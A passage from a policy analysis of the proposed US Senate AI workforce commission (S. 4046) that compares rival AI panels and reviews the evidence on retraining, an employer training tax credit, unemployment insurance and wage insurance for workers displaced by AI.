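Among privately run commissions, the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce has the remit closest to that of S. 4046. Raimondo, a Democrat, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican House speaker, lead it. Two think tanks host it, the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the left-leaning Urban Institute. It launched in June 2026 and named 20 commissioners in September, according to *AEI Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026), a release on the website of City Colleges of Chicago, which employs one of the commissioners.

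The commissioners will study jobs, skills, benefits and earnings. They plan to hold listening sessions and worker panels, visit employers, and publish policy "playbooks" as they go. They plan to finish in 2027 with a report that covers several possible AI futures. S. 4046 does not require its commission to plan for more than one future.

This commission also has more expertise in labor economics than the bill would guarantee. Its members include Georgetown public policy professor Harry Holzer, Michael Strain of AEI, and Mary Daly, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Joshua Bolten of the Business Roundtable can speak for large employers, and Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers of America, is the only current union leader among the 20 members.

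The commission uses its website to seek money from what the Urban Institute calls "philanthropic, corporate, and individual investors". Its hosts hope to influence presidential platforms as well as laws, and a final report in 2027 would be well timed for candidates in the 2028 election.

### Panels inside Congress

In late 2025, House Democrats set up the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, co-chaired by Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee. The co-chairs planned to meet throughout 2026 and cover AI's economic, safety and health effects, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy*. Their main product was to be an agenda for their own party. In June they were looking at policies to take up if Democrats won the House, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The article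 also described a party split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation.

Democrats have since won the House, so that agenda now matters more. Two other co-chairs, Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, are on the panel because they are the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, which both have jurisdiction over H.R. 8345. If they become chairs in January, they will help decide whether a reintroduced bill advances. By then they will have spent a year on their own party's commission, which could make them more interested in the subject or less interested in another panel.

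Several Senate Democrats want a select committee, a temporary committee on one subject. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan one to coordinate AI policy, as Keith reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). Ruben Gallego of Arizona has the most detailed proposal. He wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for a committee with bipartisan leadership, subpoena power and a duty to produce "actionable legislative recommendations", according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. His committee would start with the new Congress.

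In principle, Gallego's proposal would do much of the statutory commission's work, since its list of topics includes AI's effects on workers and the economy. But the list also includes national security, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, infrastructure and energy, so unemployment benefits might get one hearing in ten. Other supporters would give jobs even lower priority. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both chambers mainly because of the danger from AI that automates AI research. Senator John Hickenlooper's letter, according to his office, presents a select committee partly as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" on AI. Republicans would have little reason to join a committee with that purpose.

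A resolution could create a select committee without a new law, but Democrats may not be able to pass it alone, because opponents can filibuster it. Unless the resolution let the committee send bills to the floor, the committee's proposals would go to the standing committees, as the commission's would.

### Senator Cruz's commission

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee that would have to approve S. 4046, has proposed a rival commission. His Commerce Committee has had the Warner–Rounds bill since March. In July, he and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, introduced the Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act, which went to the same committee. Its commission of 17 experts would advise Congress on the ethics of AI, robotics, biotechnology and other technologies, according to States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete*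 (2026).

The two commissions would overlap very little. Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, told States Newsroom that the Cruz–Warnock plan seems to leave out labor displacement and the economic effects of data centers. The Cruz–Warnock commission would also last much longer, until 2032. The plan would authorize $2 million a year for five years, which Congress would still have to appropriate.

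Cruz evidently does not object to AI commissions in principle. He could have given S. 4046 a hearing, but there is no evidence that he held it back in favor of his own bill. His preferences will matter less starting in January, when a Democrat takes over the committee and both bills lapse.

| Panel | Who runs or funds it | Deadline | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP–NVIDIA task force | SCSP and NVIDIA | Finished December 2026 | 19 recommendations |
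| AEI–Urban commission | Two think tanks, seeking private donations | 2027 | Playbooks and a final report |
| House Democratic commission | House Democrats | Meetings through 2026 | Policies for the new majority |
| Senate select committee (proposed) | The Senate | None set | Hearings and recommendations |
| Cruz–Warnock commission (proposed) | $2 million a year, if Congress appropriates it | Closes in 2032 | Hearings, reports and advice on ethics |
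| S. 4046 commission (proposed) | $5.25 million, appropriated in the bill | 13 months after enactment | Job and revenue estimates, then recommended laws |

### The same people, again

Brynjolfsson and Raimondo both sit on the SCSP–NVIDIA task force and the AEI–Urban commission, and Brynjolfsson personally endorsed S. 4046. Both are also involved, with Holcomb and Ryan, in RAISE US, a nonprofit that Raimondo and Holcomb founded in June 2026. It has more than $500 million for training programs with states and employers, about 95 times the statutory commission's budget, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

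Congress has also paid for this kind of study before. The defense act of January 2021, which enacted the Solarium proposals, requested one from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, another member of the SCSP–NVIDIA task force, co-chaired the study committee. The committee's report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), concluded that AI would very likely advance much further but that experts disagreed about the details and timing.

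The overlap is a serious argument against another panel. A new commission would probably hear from many of the same economists, and might include some of them as members. Thirteen months later it could well recommend better data, AI lessons in schools and portable training accounts, which the sponsors' own task force has just recommended. Raimondo also praised Senator Mark Kelly's bill in September and urged legislators to "begin to act now", according to his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

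None of the other panels appears to have endorsed the statutory commission as a body. SCSP's action arm endorsed it in March, and so did Jobs for the Future, whose president, Maria Flynn, sits on the AEI–Urban commission. The bill's two sponsors co-chaired the task force, but EconoTimes' account of its 19 recommendations includes no call for the commission.

### Who pays, and what they leave out

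The best argument for a public commission is that private panels depend on people with a stake in the findings. NVIDIA sells the chips that a tax on AI computing would make more expensive, and OpenAI's policy chief sat on the task force. The task force's report proposes no specific tax, but it recommends subsidized AI accounts and usage credits for students and small businesses, which would bring AI companies more customers.

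This doesn't prove that the funders shaped the report, though it looks suspicious. Industry and philanthropy would lead the partnership that provides the subsidized accounts, so the companies might bear some of the cost. Bipartisan panels also tend to be vague about taxes no matter who funds the panels, as one would expect after the 2010 fiscal commission failed. Panel members can also agree on a problem but disagree about solutions. The members of a private workforce commission endorsed the diagnosis and the need for urgent action in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *A National at Risk to a National at Work* (2026), but noted that they might not agree on every detail of every recommendation.

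Companies could also play a part in the Warner–Rounds commission, despite its public funding, because it could accept donated staff and computing power. Its advantage over private panels is that the law would require it to make recommendations on taxation and unemployment insurance, while they can leave out whatever their members or donors find awkward.

### What only the statutory commission could deliver

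No other existing or proposed panel would combine outside experts who vote, legislators from both chambers and the power to subpoena employers. The AEI–Urban commission can ask an insurer how many claims AI now handles, but the insurer can decline to answer. A Senate select committee could compel an answer, but only senators would vote on how to respond.

The commission would also differ from other panels because the U.S. Senate bill, S. 4046, requires written assessments from four cabinet secretaries. An administration can ignore a private report, but under the bill the Treasury would have to respond in writing to a proposed AI tax, and the Labor Department to a proposed change in benefits. Even if the assessments were short and dismissive, Congress would know the departments' objections before it started drafting.

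Still, although the bill commits four legislators to a process with deadlines, it does not bind anyone to the result. If the two co-chairs never agreed to issue a subpoena, the commission would have little evidence that the AEI–Urban commission could not get through voluntary requests.

A reintroduced bill should therefore require less of the commission. The commission does not need to spend months concluding again that schools should teach AI. It could start from the task force's recommendations and, on the calendar above, would have the AEI–Urban report at least three months before its own was due. It would then have more time to collect evidence that employers won't volunteer and to work out who would pay for the benefits and training that the other panels propose.

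## Does retraining work, and what is known about AI education?

Most of these panels want more training, and S. 4046 would require its commission to recommend laws on both reskilling and AI education. Researchers have studied reskilling for a long time, and the results are mildly discouraging. The average American program helps people a little, and a few programs help a lot but have proved hard to copy. There is much less evidence on AI education.

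### The federal training system

The federal government has paid for job training on a large scale since 1962. The current law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), funds local job centers and training vouchers, with separate funding for low-income adults and for "dislocated" workers, who have lost stable jobs.

About 500,000 people a year take part in those two programs, and around 200,000 of them get vouchers, according to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026). The vouchers cost about $500 million in total, or $2,500 each. In the wider WIOA system, which includes people who only get help with their job search, about 5% of participants receive training.

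Voucher holders choose from more than 75,000 courses, with no comparable figures on how graduates do. Truck driving is the most common job after training, held by 16% of trainees. Another 13% work as nurses or medical assistants.

### What the evaluations found

Training programs are hard to judge mainly because people who sign up may be more motivated than people who don't, and might have found better jobs anyway. Randomized trials solve this by assigning places at random.

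The largest recent trial of the federal system tested WIOA's predecessor, the Workforce Investment Act. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers randomly assigned about 35,000 people in 28 local areas to three groups. One group could use every service, including funded training, another could get one-on-one counseling but no funded training, and the third could get only basic help such as job listings. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that counseling raised employment and earnings, but access to training had no positive effect in the 30 months after enrollment.

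Jacobs calls the evidence on training inconclusive, and the trial's design helps explain why. Many people with access to funded training did not take it, and some of those denied it trained elsewhere, so the groups differed less in training than the design suggests. Thirty months is also a short time to recover the cost of a long course. The trial is stronger evidence for funding counseling than against funding training.

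David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic combined 56 randomized American studies in an August 2026 review. According to Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, a training offer raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year on average, and cost about $13,000 per person. The government recovered more than half of that cost through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, and the programs roughly broke even overall.

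That result is respectable for an ordinary social program but poor for a plan to absorb mass displacement. If 100 people lost their jobs and all were offered retraining, two or three more would be working than without the offer. Workshift reported that Roodman and Massenkoff doubt existing programs are "capable of meeting the moment". Anthropic would have had more reason to publish an optimistic finding, since it sells the technology that might displace these workers.

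### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest precedent for a program aimed at one cause of job loss. It gave free training, and income during that training, to people who lost their jobs to imports. Under the most generous rules, this support lasted up to two and a half years. Leibenluft writes that officials approved none of the 26 applications in the program's first six years. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, so it now serves only workers approved before then.

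Studies of TAA disagree. The most cited one, published by the research firm Mathematica in 2012, compared participants with similar unemployed people who had not taken part. Participants were much less likely to be working in the first two years, when many were in class. By the fourth year, a small gap remained. Participants had "almost entirely closed the gap", in the words Leibenluft quotes, while Jacobs stresses that they still worked less and earned slightly less.

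A 2011 study by Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci, which Leibenluft also describes, found no evidence that TAA improved employment for participants overall. But participants who trained were 10–12 percentage points more likely to find work than those who did not. Participants could get a waiver from training, so those who trained may have been more motivated, which could explain some of the difference.

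Benjamin Hyman reached a much more favorable conclusion in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Federal investigators decided whether each group of laid-off workers qualified. Using records on about 300,000 people, Hyman compared workers whose cases happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose cases went to strict ones. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year.

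Hyman's design is the most convincing of the three, because a worker's motivation does not affect which investigator gets the case. The study also followed people for longer, which matters when gains come after the costs. But approval brought income support as well as training, so the result is good evidence for TAA as a package but weaker evidence for training alone, though Hyman credits training with the lasting gains.

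### Sector programs

Sector programs prepare people for jobs in one industry, and employers in it help decide what to teach. The best have raised pay by $5,000–$10,000 a year, according to Workshift's account of the Roodman–Massenkoff review. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* calls the effects in several randomized trials "large and lasting".

The training program Year Up gives low-income people aged 18–24 six months of classes, mostly in office and IT skills, and then a six-month internship with a company. David Fein and Jill Hamadyk's *Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth* (2018) reported on a trial with about 2,500 applicants. Soon after the program ended, applicants who had been offered a place were earning about $1,900 (53%) more per quarter than those who had not.

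A trial of four providers that all followed the WorkAdvance model had less even results. Richard Hendra and colleagues found in *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (2016) that second-year earnings rose by about 14% on average. The gain was about a quarter at Per Scholas, which trains IT technicians in New York, but there was no measurable gain at St. Nicks Alliance, another New York provider. A written model evidently leaves out some of what makes a program work, which fits Roodman and Massenkoff's finding that attempts to copy the best programs have often failed.

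### Why the results differ

Sector programs screen applicants, often with tests and interviews, and turn many away. The trials assigned places at random among people who had passed the screening, so the screening does not invalidate the results, but they apply only to similar people. If Congress paid Year Up to accept everyone, the average gain would probably fall.

Employers are also more likely to interview graduates of a course they helped design. A provider can take years to build those relationships and learn to track local demand, so a new one cannot buy either with its first federal grant. The American Enterprise Institute's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* (2023) is more optimistic about growth, but says it will require shorter routes into jobs, among other changes. A trial would have to establish whether a shorter Year Up would work as well.

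Trainees also need income while they study. Leung and Pei (2023) compared unemployed Ohio workers who enrolled in college with similar workers who did not. The students earned less for the first two years and about 6% more after three to four years. Someone with children and no savings may have to turn down a course even if it is free and would raise their pay later. Year Up pays a stipend and TAA paid an allowance, but a WIOA voucher mainly covers the course.

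Finally, retraining requires job openings. If a town has ten openings for medical assistants and a college trains thirty, the course may affect who gets the jobs without adding any. Trials can miss this problem because a trainee who takes a job from someone outside the study still counts as a success. The problem matters more as programs get larger.

### Would the results carry over to AI?

Most of the trials enrolled young or low-income jobseekers and trained them to be nursing aides, IT support technicians or welders. For a claims adjuster who had earned $75,000, a $1,000 gain would be small compared with the lost salary, and many of the jobs on offer would pay less than the old one. Roodman and Massenkoff caution that sector programs do not suit skilled professionals well, because such workers might have to study for years before matching their old earnings.

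Not all of these people will need a program. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) found that of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, about 26.5 million are in occupations whose workers are better placed than most to manage a job change. But 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt.

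If one in ten of those 6.1 million lost their jobs and the government offered all 610,000 an average program, it would cost about $7.9 billion, roughly 16 times present spending on vouchers. As a result, 12,000–18,000 more of them would be working.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) provide the most encouraging evidence on exposed workers in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* They started with 1.6 million spells of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023, and kept about 108,000 with complete records. They matched each trainee with a similar person from the same broad occupation and year who had only received help looking for work. Trainees from the more exposed occupations earned about $1,470 (14%) more per quarter than their matches over the next nine months. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained somewhat more.

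Workers who trained for another AI-exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than exposed workers as a whole. In a later revision with data through 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed work.

These gains are much larger than the average in the randomized trials, which is a reason for caution. Matching cannot rule out that trainees were more determined than the people they were compared with. Hyman and colleagues point out that caseworkers decide who may train, which makes enrollment partly luck, but caseworkers may also favor people they expect to succeed. The "exposed" group includes many former cashiers and customer service staff who lost work for ordinary reasons years before ChatGPT, so the term does not mean that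 AI took anyone's job. Karen Ni, a co-author of the study, told Harvard University (2025) that the results do not justify telling everyone to "go do a job-training program".

The gains also may not carry over to workers displaced by AI. In the first version of the study, they came mostly from years when employers were badly short of staff. If AI displaced people on a large scale, they would be looking for work when few employers were hiring.

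Jacobs and Canedy reported less encouraging results. In 23 million WIOA records from 2017–2023, they found that 45% of participants with adequate records returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. About three-quarters of those who received training earned more afterward, but fewer than 40% moved to jobs less dependent on routine mental tasks. Many had enrolled when their earnings were unusually low, so part of the increase would probably have happened without training.

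The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Few of the people counted in Jacobs and Canedy's figures on returning to old jobs had received any training, whereas everyone in the Hyman study's treated group had. Jacobs and Canedy also measured how routine a job is, which is a good guide to its exposure to older forms of automation but a poor guide to its exposure to AI. They found the best outcomes among apprentices, who made up 2% of WIOA trainees in 2023–24.

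### When the target job changes

The longer a course lasts, the more the job it leads to can change. Suppose a laid-off bookkeeper starts a two-year course in data analysis. At the pace METR measured, the length of software tasks that AI can do would grow about a hundredfold before graduation, but only about threefold during a six-month course. Employers adopt AI much more slowly than its abilities grow, but they base hiring decisions partly on what they expect AI to be able to do.

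The retraining programs with the best results teach what particular employers want now, and those job-specific skills are the most likely to become obsolete, as Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser, noted in a paper on early-career workers that Workshift described. The usual response to this risk is to teach general skills that are useful in many jobs, such as writing clearly or dealing with upset customers, or to keep courses short so that trainees risk less of their time.

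Apprenticeships partly address this problem, because the employer can change what an apprentice learns as the work changes. Training people for jobs that AI seems less likely to take over soon, such as nursing, is another partial solution. The Hyman study supports this approach for past trainees, though hospitals can hire only a limited number of retrained workers. Neither approach would help much if AI could do most jobs. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) concedes that in this case "realistic combinations of retraining, job matching, and mobility policy" might not restore full employment.

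### Three kinds of AI education

"AI education" can mean basic AI literacy, learning to use AI in an occupation, or technical training to build and maintain AI systems. S. 4046 does not distinguish among them, although AI education in a high school, a hospital and an engineering department would need very different laws.

Basic AI literacy means knowing roughly what AI systems do, where they go wrong and how to check them. In a trial in Nigeria, schools offered randomly chosen students six weeks of after-school English lessons with Microsoft's Copilot, guided by teachers. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues, reports that these students scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The lessons mostly taught English, so the result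 is encouraging but indirect evidence for AI literacy classes, and the trial did not measure later employment.

Trials suggest that a little training in using AI within an existing occupation can backfire. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 without training and 60% of those who used it after a short introduction to prompting. The introduction may have made consultants more confident in the tool without making them better at spotting its errors.

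Longer courses may not stop people from trusting wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who saw only correct AI advice scored about 85% on diagnostic cases, while those who saw deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. But a law that counted hours of AI instruction would not measure the skill that mattered most in this trial, knowing when to disagree with the AI.

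The Per Scholas result shows that IT courses can raise pay, but it predates modern AI and concerns support technicians, not AI engineers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a newer trial of how people learn, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, against 67% for those without one. Colleges that want graduates to be able to check AI's code may have to make students write some code without AI.

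None of these four AI trials tracked people's later jobs or pay, so they do not show whether any kind of AI education raises pay or prevents displacement. In August 2025, Hyman and colleagues called the research on AI reskilling "virtually nonexistent". The commission could recommend that new federal courses admit people by lottery when there are more applicants than places, which would allow a fair comparison between those admitted and those turned away at almost no extra cost. The results would arrive long after the commission's thirteen months had ended.

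### Warner's tax credit for employers

Warner's own training proposal relies on employers. In December 2025, he and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Investing in American Workers Act, which would give companies a tax credit for spending more on training. Warner argues that the tax code rewards companies for investing in machines and software but "not nearly enough ...", according to *Congressman Krishnamoorthi, Senator Warner Introduce Bill to Help Workers Adapt* (2025), from Krishnamoorthi's office.

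There is a good economic argument for some subsidy of training. An employee who earns a certificate can take it to a competitor, while software stays with the company that bought it. Companies therefore have reason to spend less on portable skills than would be best for the economy as a whole.

Under U.S. Congress' *Investing in American Workers Act* (2025), the credit would be 20% of the amount by which a company's training spending exceeded its average over the previous three years, adjusted for inflation. Suppose a company has been spending $100,000 a year and permanently raises this to $150,000. Leaving inflation aside, the credit would shrink to nothing within four years:

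| Year | Training spending | Average of previous three years | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $150,000 | $116,667 | $6,667 |
| 3 | $150,000 | $133,333 | $3,333 |
| 4 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |

This design has the advantage that the government pays little for training that companies would have provided anyway, a risk that Lipson raises about training subsidies. But it gives companies only a weak incentive to train more. If a company's training budget keeps growing, spending an extra $1,000 this year would earn it $200 now but raise the average, reducing its credits over the next three years by a total of $200. The company would gain little more than an interest-free loan of $200.

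A company with no qualifying spending in at least one of the previous three years would instead get 10% of everything it spent. That would help companies new to training, but it could also favor those that skip a year. A company that spent a steady $150,000 a year on training would get nothing, while one that skipped a year and then spent $300,000 would get $30,000.

The credit would cover only current employees who earn up to about $96,000, so it could help a bank teller retrain before a layoff but not after one. The training must also lead to a recognized credential, such as a license, a degree or an industry certificate. This would exclude most short courses on using AI at work, unless they came with a state-recognized certificate. A separate bill, the AI Workforce Training Act, would create its own tax credit, according to MeriTalk.

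Companies with receipts under $5 million could take up to $250,000 of the credit against payroll taxes, which helps those that owe little income tax. Workday and Jobs for the Future support the bill and later endorsed the commission. Warner has been trying to pass the credit since at least 2019, when ProPublica's *S.538* listed a version with the same 20% rate and only Democratic cosponsors. The current bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and IFEBP's *U.S. Legislative Tracker* listed no further action by the summer of 2026.

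The sponsors call the research tax credit a "proven model", but success in encouraging research would not show that a similar credit produces useful training. The bill would require employers to report the race, ethnicity and gender of the people they trained, but not what happened to their jobs or pay. The Treasury could check whether the credit had helped trainees by matching them to states' existing wage records.

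## Would unemployment insurance reach the people AI displaces?

Someone who loses a job to AI needs money for rent long before training could lead to a new job. Unemployment insurance is the main public source of that money, and S. 4046 would require the commission to recommend laws on it. The system covers laid-off office workers well in some states and badly in others. It pays nothing to most freelancers or to graduates who never get a first job, even though the best evidence so far of AI's effects concerns young people whom employers did not hire.

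### How the system works

Congress sets some broad rules for unemployment insurance, and each state runs its own program, with its own benefits, time limits and eligibility tests. Employers fund the system through payroll taxes. The federal tax is 6% of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, but a credit normally reduces it to 0.6%, or $42 a year for anyone who earns at least $7,000. State taxes pay for ordinary benefits. An employer's state tax rate rises after layoffs, but only up to a limit, so companies that lay off many people may not bear the full cost, as AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out. Employers also have a reason to contest claims, to avoid the higher rate.

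Applicants must usually have lost a job through no fault of their own and be looking for another. They must also have earned enough during a "base period", typically the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. In 2016 the minimum earnings required ranged from $130 to $4,860 across states, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026). The benefit is a fraction of earlier pay, up to a weekly cap. PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes benefit rules, lists caps from $235 in Mississippi to just over $1,000 in Massachusetts, and time limits from 12 to 30 weeks.

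About 5.3 million people drew regular unemployment benefits in 2025, at a total cost of $34.4 billion, according to the Department of Labor. In the year to March 2026, the average benefit was $481 a week and the average claim lasted just under 16 weeks. About 40% of recipients used up all the benefits they were entitled to.

Most unemployed people don't receive unemployment benefits. In a typical week of April 2026, about 1.8 million people claimed them, or about one in four of the roughly seven million who were unemployed. In 2024 the share ranged from under 9% in Kentucky to nearly 59% in Minnesota, according to *Boosting Economic Resilience* (2025) from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers and has endorsed Senator Wyden's bill.

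The share of a state's unemployed people who receive benefits can be low because its rules exclude people or because eligible people do not apply. In the St. Louis Fed's state averages for 1996–2016, the share of unemployed people who were eligible ranged from 30.5% in Alaska to 70.3% in New Hampshire, and the share of eligible people who claimed ranged from 44.6% to 88.3%. If 60% of unemployed people are eligible and half of those apply, 30% receive benefits.

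### Four people who lose income to AI

Suppose a paralegal who has earned $1,200 a week for several years loses the job after AI takes over most of the firm's document review. The paralegal would qualify for unemployment insurance in both Massachusetts and Mississippi, but for different amounts. Massachusetts would pay about half the old salary, $600 a week, for 26–30 weeks depending on local unemployment, for a total of $15,600 to $18,000. Mississippi caps benefits at $235 a week, about a fifth of the old salary, so the total over 26 weeks would be $6,110.

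A freelance translator whose orders stop coming would get nothing in either state, because no employer pays the payroll tax that would entitle the translator to benefits. About 16.5 million people were self-employed in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*.

A graduate who is never hired has not lost a job and has no earnings in the base period. A graduate who briefly holds a first job may not qualify either. If the graduate started work in April and the employer cut the job in early July, the usual base period would end in March, before the graduate earned any wages. Many states check more recent wages in such cases, but not all do.

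The fourth person is a claims adjuster who keeps the job but whose weekly pay falls from $1,200 to $900 because AI now does the harder part of the work. The adjuster gets no unemployment benefits because the job is still full time. Many states accept a large pay cut as a good reason to quit. In those states, the adjuster could collect benefits by quitting.

| Person | Benefit now | Under Wyden's bill | Source of the gap |
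|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal, Massachusetts | $600 a week, 26–30 weeks | $900 a week, at least 26 weeks | Money |
| Paralegal, Mississippi | $235 a week, 26 weeks | About $640 a week, at least 26 weeks | Money |
| Freelance translator | None | A flat allowance | Eligibility rules |
| Graduate never hired | None | A flat allowance | Eligibility rules |
| Adjuster on lower pay | None, unless hours fall | None, unless hours fall | Eligibility rules |

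### Higher and longer benefits

The figures for the paralegal come from the draft text of Senator Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). By January 2028, every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace at least 75% of a worker's pay in the highest-paid quarter of the base period, up to the state's cap. The cap could be no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. If that average is $960 in Mississippi, the cap would rise to at least $640. States would also have to count the most recent quarter's wages for people who would otherwise fail the earnings test, which would help the graduate with the short first job.

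The bill's rules for partial benefits look too generous when combined with the 75% rate. States would have to ignore earnings worth a third of the full weekly benefit. Suppose the adjuster's employer halved the job's hours, and pay fell from $1,200 to $600 a week. The state would ignore $300 of those earnings and subtract the other $300 from the full benefit of $900, leaving a benefit of $600. The adjuster would still receive $1,200 a week while working half the hours.

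Wyden's announcement includes no total cost, but the Labor Department's figures allow a rough estimate. If the average benefit rose by half, as it would for the paralegal in Massachusetts, and nobody claimed more often or for longer, the cost would rise by about $17 billion a year. Getting more people onto benefits would cost more. NELP calculates that 2.4 million more people would have received support in 2024 if every state had matched Minnesota. That would more than double the number of people on benefits and, at the present cost per claimant, raise annual spending from $34 billion to about $80 billion.

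Wyden's proposal would automatically extend benefits to as much as 52 weeks, and the federal government would pay the full cost of the extensions. They would cost little while unemployment stayed low. An extension program already exists, but its main trigger depends on how many people are claiming benefits, not how many are out of work. A state with strict rules has few claimants, so it may not trigger an extension even when many people are unemployed.

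The national or state unemployment rate is also a poor trigger for extra support when AI displaces workers in only a few occupations. If all of the country's roughly 370,000 paralegals lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, the national rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. Third Way would expand support when layoffs spike. That trigger would probably react sooner, but it would still miss a fall in hiring.

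### Covering freelancers and new graduates

Wyden's bill would create a "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside the regular system. A 2025 version of his reforms made the allowance available to the self-employed and people new to the labor force and set it at $250 a week, according to Senator Bennet's office (2025). If a million people drew that amount for 26 weeks, the allowance would cost $6.5 billion, about a fifth of what regular benefits cost in 2025.

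The allowance would help the translator and the graduate more than any increase in regular benefits, but it would be harder to administer. A laid-off paralegal has a final paycheck and an employer who can confirm the date. A translator whose orders fell from twelve a month to three might be unemployed or just having a slow spring, and only the translator's own records would show which.

Congress temporarily covered the self-employed during the pandemic. Equitable Growth reports that the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose as high as 88%, though it was 90% in California and only 25% in Florida. This shows that states can reach freelancers, but that making people eligible does not ensure they receive benefits. Fraud was also widespread, partly because states often had no payroll records to check claims against.

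### Wage insurance

Wage insurance has unusually good evidence behind it. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to people aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to imports. The insurance paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Someone whose wage fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year, bringing their income to $45,000.

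In theory, the subsidy makes a low offer more attractive, so people search harder and turn down fewer jobs. They might also settle for worse jobs and stay in them after the payments end.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) tested this with records on 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. It compared people who lost their jobs shortly after turning 50 with people slightly too young to qualify for wage insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work, so a simple comparison could understate the effect of wage insurance. To correct for this, Hyman and colleagues subtracted the difference at age 50 among workers whose firms had been denied trade assistance.

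Eligible workers were 8–17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The difference faded to zero after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, excluding the subsidies, than those just too young to qualify, who averaged $68,630. They gained mainly by returning to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that eligible workers accepted lower wages than other displaced workers, or that wage insurance helped people move into new industries, which its supporters had hoped it would do.

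The program more than paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. But it was very small, with only about 30,000 people receiving payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging $5,600 each. If millions were eligible, they might compete with one another for the same jobs, and employers who knew about the subsidy might offer lower wages. The study also provides little evidence about 25-year-olds, who have more to gain from waiting for a job with room to advance.

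The workers just under 50 could get extended benefits only if they enrolled in training, which kept some out of work at first. Simulations by Hyman and colleagues suggest that this does not explain the results. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia workers, found that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects. Trials in Canada and Germany had weaker or unclear results, partly because few people used the programs. Canada required participants to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not.

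A version for AI would need different limits. If the paralegal, who earned $62,400 a year, took a job at $45,000, the TAA formula would pay $8,700 in the first year, and payments would reach the $10,000 cap early in the second. A job at $52,000 would bring no payment. The adjuster who stayed with the same employer would also get nothing, because the program required a new job.

### Do benefits keep people out of work?

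Solon, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, and Gramm, a former Republican senator, warn that larger safety nets have "the potential to idle millions of workers". Economists agree that benefits lengthen unemployment somewhat, because people receiving them can be choosier about jobs, but they disagree about the size of the effect.

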